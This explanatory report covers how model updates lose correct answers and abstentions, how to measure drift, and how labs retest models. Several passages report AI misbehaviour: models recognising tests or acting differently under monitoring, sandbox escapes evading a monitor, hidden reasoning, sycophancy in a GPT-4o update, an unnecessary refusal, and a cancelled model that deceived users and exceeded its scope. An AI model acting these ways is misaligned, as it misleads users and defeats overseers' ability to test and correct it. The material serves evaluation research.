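Researchers developed the main methods for preventing negative flips between 2019 and 2024, mostly on models that are now old. The simplest is the penalty that Bansal and colleagues introduced. If *L* is the ordinary training error on an example, the new error is

$$L_c = L + \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{old version right}] \cdot L$$

The bracket equals 1 if the old version got the example right and 0 otherwise. With λ = 2, a mistake on an example the old version got right counts three times as much as any other mistake.

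**Distillation from the old version.** Xie and colleagues used the old model as a teacher. They couldn't train on the number of negative flips directly, because that number changes in jumps, while training needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights. They used the difference between the two versions' probabilities instead:

$$L = \sum_x \Bigl[-\log p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) + \alpha\, f(x)\, \text{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

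Here *y* is the correct answer, and *f*(*x*) is 1 if the example is currently a negative flip and 0 otherwise. The new version therefore learns from the old one only on examples that the old one got right and the new one currently gets wrong.

Xie and colleagues also tried taking a majority vote among five newly trained models, which doesn't use the old model. When the old and new models were both BERT-base, voting lowered the average flip rate from 4.3% to 1.9%, compared with 3.0% for distillation. This suggests that many of those flips came from random differences between training runs, which voting evens out. When the new model was BERT-large, distillation worked better.

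**Averaging the weights.** Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, fine-tuned the old model on a larger dataset and then mixed the old and new weights:

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

If a weight was 0.4 in the old version and is 0.8 in the new one, α = 0.25 gives a weight of 0.7 in the mixed model. A developer can choose α after training, for instance after users complain about lost answers, and the mixed model takes no more compute to run than the new one.

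The method requires the new version to start as a copy of the old one. When Schumann and colleagues instead trained the new version from the original pre-trained model, most mixtures of the two were inaccurate. The hospital could therefore use weight averaging when it fine-tunes its current model further, but not when it changes the base model.

**Running both versions.** Lai, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatibility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion*, kept the old model and trained a small network, the gate, to decide how much to rely on it for each question:

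$$z = (1-g)\,\frac{z_{\text{old}}}{T} + g\,z_{\text{new}}$$

The *z* values are the raw scores for each possible answer, *T* scales the old model's scores, and the gate sets *g* between 0 and 1. When *g* is close to 0, the old model's scores determine the answer. Across three tasks and two kinds of update, this method removed 62% of negative flips on average without lowering accuracy. However, the developer has to keep running the old model, or at least store its scores for common questions.

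**Keeping better replies during preference training.** Open-ended replies are rarely just right or wrong. In *FlipGuard* (2024), Zhu, Liu and colleagues therefore count a negative flip when the new reply is worse than the old one. During training they add a penalty only in those cases:

$$L = L_{\text{align}} + \gamma\,\mathbf{1}\bigl[R_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{new}} > \epsilon\bigr]\;\text{KL}\bigl(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}\bigr)$$

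*L*<sub>align</sub> is the usual error in preference training, *R* measures the quality of a reply, and π is a version's probabilities. On a Chinese dataset about responsibility and safety, GPT-4 Turbo judged 53.6% of replies to be worse after ordinary DPO training, and 28.0% with FlipGuard. Applying the penalty to every example gave 41.9%.

Zhu and colleagues also give an example of an unnecessary refusal. The original model answered "What are the toughest questions in the world?" with a list, but after ordinary preference training it avoided a direct answer. The model trained with FlipGuard still answered. However, FlipGuard penalizes only changes that lower the measured quality of an answer. If the quality measure scores a confident guess above "I don't know", replacing an abstention with a guess counts as an improvement and is never penalized.

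**A compatibility adapter.** In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues addressed the case in which a provider replaces the base model and a developer has to retrain an adapter for it. They begin with the retrained adapter and train it further. For each token, the adapter learns to match the new version's probabilities if its current prediction is right, and the old version's if its prediction is wrong:

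$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[m_i\,\text{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{old},i}\,\|\,p_i\bigr) + (1-m_i)\,\text{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{new},i}\,\|\,p_i\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* are the adapter's probabilities for token *i*, and *m<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if its prediction for that token is wrong and 0 if it is right.

The table compares some results, with negative flips as a share of all questions:

| Method and update | Flips, ordinary update | Flips, with method | Accuracy, ordinary update | Accuracy, with method |
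|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Distillation, BERT-base to BERT-large, seven tasks | 4.6% | 2.9% | 86.1% | 87.3% |
| Weight averaging, more data, banking questions | 3.0% | 0.8% | 86.2% | 85.5% |
| Gated fusion, BERT-base to BERT-large, one task | 2.7% | 0.7% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| MUSCLE, Llama 1 to Llama 2, everyday situations | 10.3% | 6.1% | 72.9% | 79.5% |
| MUSCLE, Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, everyday situations | 3.1% | 3.3% | 78.0% | 77.9% |
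| MUSCLE, Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, school maths | 2.0% | 2.0% | 30.0% | 27.0% |

Part of MUSCLE's success with Llama 2 comes from higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to lose an answer. But negative flips fell by 41% while errors fell by only about a quarter, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the result. The last row shows that learning from a weak old version can make the new version worse. The old version in that row, Phi 1, solved only 3% of the maths problems.

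*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) extends these ideas to image classifiers that have to learn new categories. Its method preserves the gap between the score for the right category and the next highest score, so that a small shift in scores doesn't change the answer, but the model may then learn the new categories less well. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) comes from research on making a new search model's numerical descriptions of items comparable with those already stored.

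None of these training methods was designed to prevent lost abstentions in a general assistant. A developer could adapt them to questions that nobody can answer by marking abstention as the correct answer. A lost abstention would then be an ordinary negative flip, and the same penalties would apply. All the methods require access to a model's weights or raw scores, so they are of little use to a customer who uses a closed model through an API.

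### Predicting which answers an update will lose

If a developer can't prevent negative flips, software might still detect the risky questions and send them to the old version or to a person. Sheng and Lu tested how well this works on six updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They used two multiple-choice tests, two sets of maths problems and two sets of programming tasks. They treated the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 separately because the new model was so much stronger. For the other five, these are the shares of the old version's right answers that the new version lost:

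| Update | Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH) | Programming (MBPP) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 29.3% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 29.1% | 8.1% | 20.0% | 10.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 28.3% | 23.6% | 55.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 27.4% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | 24.7% | 4.9% | 17.7% | 12.9% |

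On the harder maths problems, Llama 3.1 lost a fifth of its predecessor's right answers, although its accuracy was 23.6 points higher. The multiple-choice figures probably overstate the loss of knowledge. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and the old versions were right less than half the time. Some of their right answers must have been lucky guesses, and a new version would often get those questions wrong even if it had lost no knowledge.

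The most obvious warning sign of a flip is low confidence in the new version's answer. Among the multiple-choice questions that the old version got right, low confidence separated flips from kept answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85. But when the software is in use, nobody knows which questions the old version would have got right. Across all questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, presumably because confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong.

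Other signals compare the two versions. One of them, likelihood drift, measures how much more probable the new version's answer is under the new version than under the old one, averaged over the answer's *T* tokens:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\log p_{\text{new}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{old}}(y_t)\bigr]$$

A high value means the old version would have been unlikely to write this answer. This signal and a related one added the most information on programming tasks and often helped on the harder maths problems. Confidence was usually enough for multiple-choice questions and school maths. Even within one kind of task, the best signal varied between updates, and combining signals rarely helped.

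Sheng and Lu hypothesize that the form of the answer explains the pattern. A multiple-choice answer is a single decision, and the model's confidence describes that decision fairly well. A program can fail because of one bad line even if the model was confident about most of it, so they think comparing the whole text adds information that confidence misses.

They then simulated a system that sends the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. Choosing questions at random would catch about 10% of the flips. The last column gives the effect of the comparison signal on overall accuracy:

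| Update and test | Flips caught by confidence | Flips caught by comparing versions | Change in accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, school maths | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, programming (MBPP) | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, programming (HumanEval) | 0.0% | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

Sending a question back can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, and in the first two cases these losses equalled or exceeded the gains. The only clear gain, in the last row, was three problems out of 164. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance would probably do worse.

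Returning to the old version for every question is usually a poor remedy too. In the study of relevance judgments, updating from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgments, but going back would have lost 21.8% of the newer model's. Either kind of fallback also works only until the provider shuts down the old version.

### Does compatibility preserve old faults?

A new version that copies its predecessor may also copy its mistakes. Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method could transfer old biases, but they did not test whether it does. The risk arises because the adapter learns from the old version whenever its own prediction is wrong, even if the old version was wrong too.

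They did this partly on purpose. They argue that users learn to work around familiar mistakes, so if the new version can't give a right answer, it should at least give the same wrong one. The nurses who had children's doses checked had learned to work around a mistake in this way. But the argument fails when users haven't noticed the mistake, because repeating a wrong dose that nobody catches doesn't make it safer.

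The objection applies much less to the method of Xie and colleagues, which uses the old version as a teacher only where it was right. It applies more to some compatibility scores. One of the two that Srivastava and colleagues propose is the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made. Suppose the old version made 100 errors, and the new one repeats two of them and adds three. The new version scores only 40%, although it fixes 98 old errors. A developer who tried to maximise this score would have a reason to leave old errors in place. The score is more useful for finding the three new errors so that somebody can review them.

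Lost correct answers aren't always worth recovering. Srivastava and colleagues point out that a benchmark may contain cases users rarely meet, and that giving up some compatibility for accuracy can be sensible when little is at stake. The correct answer can also change. If doctors have lowered the recommended dose of a drug since the hospital wrote its test, the new version's correct answer will look like a negative flip until somebody updates the reference answer. Someone who knows the subject should therefore read the flips before a developer trains a model to undo them.

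### Which old abstentions to keep

A new version that can answer more questions correctly should abstain less, so the hospital shouldn't try to keep all 150 of the old version's abstentions. Suppose 60 of the 150 questions lack a necessary fact, such as the child's weight, and the other 90 are answerable but the old version couldn't answer them correctly. The new version abstains on 35 of the 60 and answers 25 wrongly. It answers all of the other 90, getting 50 right and 40 wrong.

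The hospital should want the new version to abstain on all 60 questions, since no version can answer them. The 90 are harder to judge because the new version has learned 50 of the answers. But each error loses 4 points, so its answers to these questions score −110 in total. It would have done better to abstain on all 90, as the old version did.

Sorting the questions by subject may help. If 50 of the 90 are about newly approved drugs and the new version gets 45 of them (90%) right, the old abstentions on that subject are out of date. If the other 40 are about rare diseases and the new version gets only 5 right, the hospital should keep those abstentions. The hospital should check that this difference holds on new questions, because groups this small can differ by chance.

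While both versions are available, the hospital could also run both on every question and call the pharmacist whenever the old version abstains and the new one answers. In the example, this sends 115 questions to the pharmacist, which prevents 65 wrong answers but also withholds 50 right ones. That leaves 710 right answers and 125 wrong ones, for a score of 210 points, higher than either version alone. The hospital could lift the rule for questions about newly approved drugs once further tests confirm that the new version answers them correctly, and keep it for questions with a missing weight.

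## How to tell a real change from noise

Suppose the hospital's assistant abstains on 60% of a set of unanswerable questions before an update and on 55% after it. The drop may be real, or it may be noise. A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same version can score 60% on Monday and 57% on Tuesday, and the AI judge that labels the replies also makes mistakes. Before acting on the 5-point drop, the hospital needs to know how much the score varies between tests of an unchanged model.

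### The dispute over GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In its most famous result, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June, according to the original figures reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tried 500 composite numbers in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, GPT-4's behaviour had changed but its ability had not.

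Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy on the full set fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. This doesn't refute the criticism, because Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are even or end in 5. If the March version still classified 97.6% of the primes correctly, it must have classified about 70% of the composites correctly, and it could have come close to that using only the last digit.

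Most of the drop probably came from the June version ignoring the prompt's instruction to think step by step. The March version wrote 638 characters on average, but the June version wrote about four, which is just the answer. Without the instruction, even the March version scored only 59.6%.

The programming results depended on what the tester counted. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10% between the two versions, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code from both versions' answers, the share that worked rose from 52% for the earlier version to 70% for the June version.

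The June version of GPT-4 also gave opinions much less often, on 22.1% of 1,506 survey questions compared with 97.6% for the March version. That drop is far too large to be noise. GPT-3.5 answered nearly all the questions in both months, but 27% of its opinions changed between versions. To measure the noise, Chen and colleagues ran each version twice. The answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the 27% must come from the update.

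### Measuring the noise first

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) includes this kind of check in every test. The test uses questions called stems, each designed to reveal one behaviour. Thirty stems test self-interest, or whether the model turns down resources or access it doesn't need. Another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified by its operator. A separate model writes six paraphrases of each stem, which gives 180 prompts per behaviour. There are also 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. An AI classifier labels each reply as aligned or not.

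The 180 prompts aren't 180 independent pieces of evidence, because a model that fails one paraphrase of a stem will often fail the others. Kaplan therefore calculates the margin of error by repeatedly resampling whole stems.

Each model answers every prompt twice. Nothing changes between the two samples, so any difference is noise. Across 40 combinations of model and setting, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference looked statistically significant in two of the 40 cases, as expected from chance alone at the usual 5% level.

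Next, Kaplan creates changes of known strength. In the main experiments, Kaplan fine-tuned two models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Each model was compared with a copy trained only on correct answers, because even harmless fine-tuning changes a model's behavior. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on correct advice alone.

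The method also separates the sources of noise. Scoring the same 600 replies again gave the same label 98.5% of the time. In the self-interest comparisons, the classifier accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, and the models' randomness accounted for 73% to 96%. For a tester who wants more precision, adding questions is therefore a better first step than paying for a better classifier.

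Kaplan reports how large a change could have gone undetected in each "no change" result. In one comparison, the aligned share fell by 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The 90% interval ran from a fall of 9.2 points to a rise of 0.3, so the result is compatible with both no change and a substantial loss.

### A change that reasoning hid

Kaplan tested Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, with its reasoning on and off. Llama 3.1 8B doesn't reason first. The table gives the change in the share of aligned self-interest answers, in percentage points, compared with the copy trained on correct advice:

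| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

The Qwen model whose training answers were 75% harmful looked the same as the one trained on correct advice when reasoning was on, but the same weights scored 30 points lower with reasoning off. The model also gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions when it reasoned and 42% when it didn't.

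In a separate experiment with the 75% model, just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, reducing the drop from 21 points to 5. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without it. Another is that reasoning restores some of the effect of the original safety training. Reasoning also pushed every model's score towards the top of the scale, where differences are harder to see, but this can't explain a gap of 30 points.

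Kaplan also measured the models' hidden states. At 75% harmful answers, Qwen's reading for power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%. But training on correct advice had already moved this reading about twice as far as the harmful content then moved it. Like the fingerprint Zolfaghari found, such a reading can show that fine-tuning changed a model without showing that the change was harmful.

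If larger models behave the same way, reducing a model's thinking time, as OpenAI did in January 2026, could expose a change that was already in the weights. Kaplan therefore recommends testing reasoning models with reasoning both on and off.

The study is limited to two small open models and deliberate fine-tuning, and did not test a provider's real updates. Most doses had only one training run, including the 90% dose, where the change first appeared with reasoning on. Kaplan estimates that any hidden change in the 75% model is at most 3 points with reasoning on. That limit is too low, because the compared models ran on different servers, and the unmodified model's score varied by up to 3 points between servers. Kaplan also discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again, which probably hid some of the drift.

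The main experiments didn't test honesty about limits. A preliminary run included questions about whether the model discloses its limits, but only enough to detect a large shift. If a model abstains less after an update, reasoning might not hide the change, since reasoning models often write that information is missing and then answer anyway.

### How many questions a test needs

The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary if the tester repeated the test. To detect a change 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level, the change must be at least 2.8 standard errors. For two versions that answer separate sets of *n* questions, with abstention rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, this gives

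$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For a fall from 60% to 55%, the bracket is 0.24 + 0.2475 = 0.4875, and *n* is about 1,530 questions per version.

The tester needs far fewer if both versions answer the same questions. Some questions lead almost any version to abstain and others almost none, and a paired comparison removes this variation. Only the questions on which the versions differ, because one abstains and the other doesn't, provide evidence of a change. If *d* is the share of such questions, then approximately

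$$n = \frac{2.8^2\, d}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

| Design | Questions per version |
|---|---:|
| Separate questions | 1,530 |
| Same questions, versions differ on 30% | 940 |
| Same questions, versions differ on 15% | 470 |
| Same questions, versions differ on 8% | 250 |

If the old and new versions differ on 15% of 470 questions, they disagree on about 70. When the abstention rate falls by 5 points, only the old version abstains on about 47 of these questions and only the new version on about 23. If the update had made no difference, we would expect about 35 each, and a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 200 tests.

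The hospital can estimate *d* from a small trial. Part of *d* comes from the models' randomness, so asking each question several times and averaging the results also reduces the noise. Paraphrases are a poor substitute for new questions. In Kaplan's data, the similarity among paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. At that threefold increase, the hospital would need about 1,410 paraphrased prompts to match 470 distinct questions.

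Detecting a change half as large, 2.5 points, requires four times as many questions. Kaplan calculates that, for rare behaviours, telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

### How an average can hide a change

A tester who looks only at the overall score can miss a change, even with a large sample. In Kaplan's preliminary run, training on harmful advice lowered the average across seven behaviours by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But the self-interest score fell by about 18 points, which is enough to lower an equally weighted average of seven behaviours by about 2.6.

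An average score can completely hide a loss on one kind of question when the model improves on others. *AbstentionBench* has six kinds of unanswerable question, including those that leave out a necessary fact, like the nurse's question about a dose. If a new version abstains 30 percentage points less often on that kind and 6 points more often on each of the other five, the average of the six rates stays the same.

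Reporting each behaviour separately solves this problem but produces more false alarms. A tester who checks 20 behaviours at the 5% level should expect about one apparent change even if nothing has changed. The largest of many measured changes also tends to be an overestimate. When Kaplan repeated the test with new self-interest questions, the drop was 12 points instead of 18. The hospital should therefore confirm any surprising change on new questions.

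### Models that recognise tests

Larger samples don't help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models the records of 746 conversations and tasks and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models separated the two with AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. The study didn't measure whether models notice a test without being asked, or whether they act on it.

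A new version could score higher than the old one only because it recognises tests more often. Suppose both versions abstain on 50% of unanswerable questions in ordinary use and on 80% when they recognise a test. If the old version recognises 20% of the test questions and the new one recognises 80%, they will score 56% and 74%. The hospital would record a gain of 18 points even though the model abstains no more often when nurses use it.

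Kaplan's results offer some reassurance that test-like prompts did not distort the drift measurements. Two AI judges gave the prompts an average score of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. But the self-interest stems that looked most like tests drifted no less than the others, and the models mentioned being tested most often in an experiment that produced no drift. This evidence concerns accidental side effects of training, and a model that deliberately hid a change might behave differently.

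Testers often look for signs of recognition in a model's written reasoning, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the full technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

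A Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any reasoning, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. It also reports that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, and that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether they were monitored.

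The account also shows how much a comparison can depend on which runs the tester excludes. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempted escapes succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with below 15% for earlier models. But the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so it escaped undetected in at most about 16% of all runs. Testers comparing versions should report the success rate both among attempts and across all runs, because an update can change how often a model refuses as well as how often it succeeds.

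Kaplan suggests drawing test questions unpredictably from real use. The hospital could take questions nurses have asked, remove the child's weight from some of them, and otherwise keep the original wording.

### Judges that change

An AI judge can also distort a comparison. Kaplan argues that the judge doesn't have to be more capable than the model it rates, because its errors cancel out if they are the same before and after the update. That is broadly right, but consistent errors can still make a change look smaller. If a judge misses a fifth of abstentions, a fall in the abstention rate from 60% to 55% will look like a fall from 48% to 44%.

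A change in the judge is a more serious problem. Suppose the old judge recognises 80% of abstentions and its replacement recognises 90%. If the assistant's true abstention rate falls from 60% to 54%, the measured rate will rise from 48% to about 49%, and the drop won't show up in the results. This could easily happen if the tester uses an alias for the judge and doesn't notice that the provider has updated it.

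Evaluators should save every reply and have one judge score both versions' replies together, so that a change in the judge isn't mistaken for a change in the model. A judge with downloadable weights, such as the Llama 3.3 70B model that Kaplan used, stays available, whereas a provider can retire a closed one. Even a fixed judge can treat two versions differently if the new one abstains in an unfamiliar way, such as by giving a table of doses for different body weights. Evaluators should therefore check a sample of the labels for each version.

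### Detecting a change that nobody announced

A tester may not know that an update has happened. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared results for the alias "gpt-5-chat-latest" from August and October 2025. In 14 conversations of 20 turns each, a second AI model played a user who was drawn to conspiracy theories or pseudoscience, or who showed signs of mania. A fixed GPT-5 snapshot graded the replies from both dates.

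In August, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing delusions outweighed helpful behaviour such as suggesting professional help by about ten to one. In October, the helpful behaviour outweighed the harmful. Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and the August results came from an earlier project. But results for the GPT-4o alias hardly changed between the same dates, so a difference in the test probably didn't cause the reversal.

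Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's average score for harmful behaviour was 12.7 per turn through the API but 7.4 in ChatGPT. A researcher who monitors only the API could therefore miss a change in ChatGPT, or report one that ChatGPT users never experienced.

An outsider can look for unannounced changes by asking a fixed set of questions at regular intervals and saving the replies. To tell a real change from noise, the tester compares the disagreement between replies from different dates with the disagreement between replies from the same day. In the GPT-3.5 survey, disagreement was 27% across dates and at most 7% within a day. Questions on which the model's answers are evenly split are good for detecting changes, since close decisions change most easily.

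A permutation test gives a more exact answer. The tester collects several replies to each question on both dates and measures how different the two sets are. A program then mixes the replies to each question, divides them at random into two groups, and measures the difference again, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real difference is larger than 990 of the random ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) develops a formal test of whether two sets of replies come from the same model. A hospital that runs such a test every day needs a strict threshold, because a 5% false-alarm rate would produce a false alarm about every three weeks.

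Some useful signals don't require a judge. Anyone tracking the length of GPT-4's replies to the prime number questions would have noticed the 2023 update immediately. In Kaplan's experiments, the original Qwen model almost never ran out of tokens before answering, but after fine-tuning on correct advice it did so at least once on 30% of the prompts.

The hospital could check for a fault in its own testing software by sending the same questions to an open model that it runs on its own computer and never updates. If only the provider's replies change, the cause is probably on the provider's side, but it could be new model weights, a new system prompt or a different server. The hospital would then have to repeat its abstention test on the new version to find out whether the assistant still asks for a patient's weight when it is missing.

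## What laboratories retest when they change a model

A hospital can usually test a new version of its assistant only after the provider has released it. The provider can test the new version before release and hold it back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that had done well in its tests, but had to withdraw it within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

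OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company made and reviewed an update. OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, all focused on personality and helpfulness. It often tested many small post-training changes separately for each update, then combined them in one model and evaluated that model for launch.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please users at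 the expense of candour.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 0.2 higher than an agreeable one, while each of two new rewards scores the agreeable reply 0.4 higher. If the total is a weighted average, the candid reply leads by

$$0.2\,w_{\text{main}} - 0.4\,w_1 - 0.4\,w_2$$

| Rewards in use | Main weight | First new weight | Second new weight | Candid reply's lead |
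|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Main only | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Main and first | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.08 |
| Main and second | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | +0.08 |
| All three | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.04 |

A team that tested each new reward separately would find that training still favoured the candid reply. A tester would find the problem only by looking for it in the combined model.

OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, in several ways:

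| Check | What it covered | Result or role in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally looked good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
| Experts' spot checks | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Could block a launch |
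| Hallucination and deception tests | Made-up facts and misleading replies | Mostly tracked progress and did not block launches |

None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk and its researchers were studying related problems. The company also did not explicitly ask its expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

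OpenAI decided that good results everywhere else outweighed a few testers' unease and launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

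A larger trial would probably not have prevented the mistake, because it would only have measured users' approval more precisely. Approval is also a poor measure of honesty about limits. A nurse in a hurry might give a thumbs-up to "300 milligrams" and a thumbs-down to a request for the child's weight. OpenAI didn't report whether the update made GPT-4o abstain less often. Even if its tests had detected such a change, OpenAI might still have launched the update, since it used hallucination tests mostly to track progress.

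### What OpenAI promised and what it has done since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was an indirect measure or a tester's judgment. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to spot checks, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

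The company has kept at least part of this promise. The system card (safety report) it published with GPT-5 in August 2025 included results on sycophancy. In 2026 it described a way to test a new version in conditions close to ordinary use.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company estimates how often a new model will show each kind of unwanted behaviour after release. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes identifying details, and has the new model replace the old model's reply. It then searches the new replies for unwanted behaviour and bases its estimates on what it finds. After release, OpenAI can repeat the count on conversations with the released model to check its forecast.

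The study used about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and tracked 20 kinds of behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. OpenAI recorded its forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking before the release. The median forecast across all the models was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would have been 15 or about 7. Some errors were much larger.

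The method makes models much less likely to recognise that they are being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% for real ones. For some traditional benchmarks, the figure was close to 100%.

A forecast that is typically off by a factor of 1.5 could easily miss a moderate drop in how often a model abstains. Suppose the assistant's share of confident guesses about missing facts rises from 24% to 30%, a factor of 1.25. OpenAI would have a better chance of detecting this if it replayed the same conversations with both versions, because many flaws in the simulation would affect both. The company describes the method as suitable for any property of a deployed model, but its 20 categories covered misalignment and disallowed content, and it reported no results on abstention.

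Outside testers can use a weaker version of the method. When OpenAI replaced its own data with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. A hospital could get better results with its nurses' own questions, if it had saved them and had permission to use them.

OpenAI also replayed 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents based on GPT-5.4. Another model imitated the responses of the agents' tools so that the replays wouldn't change real files. This model had access to the original files and records of earlier tool calls, which made the simulated runs almost impossible to tell from real ones. In these pre-deployment tests, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 anyway, so a decline from one version to the next doesn't automatically block a release.

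In September 2026, a decline from one model to the next contributed to a decision to cancel a release. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported the actions it had taken.

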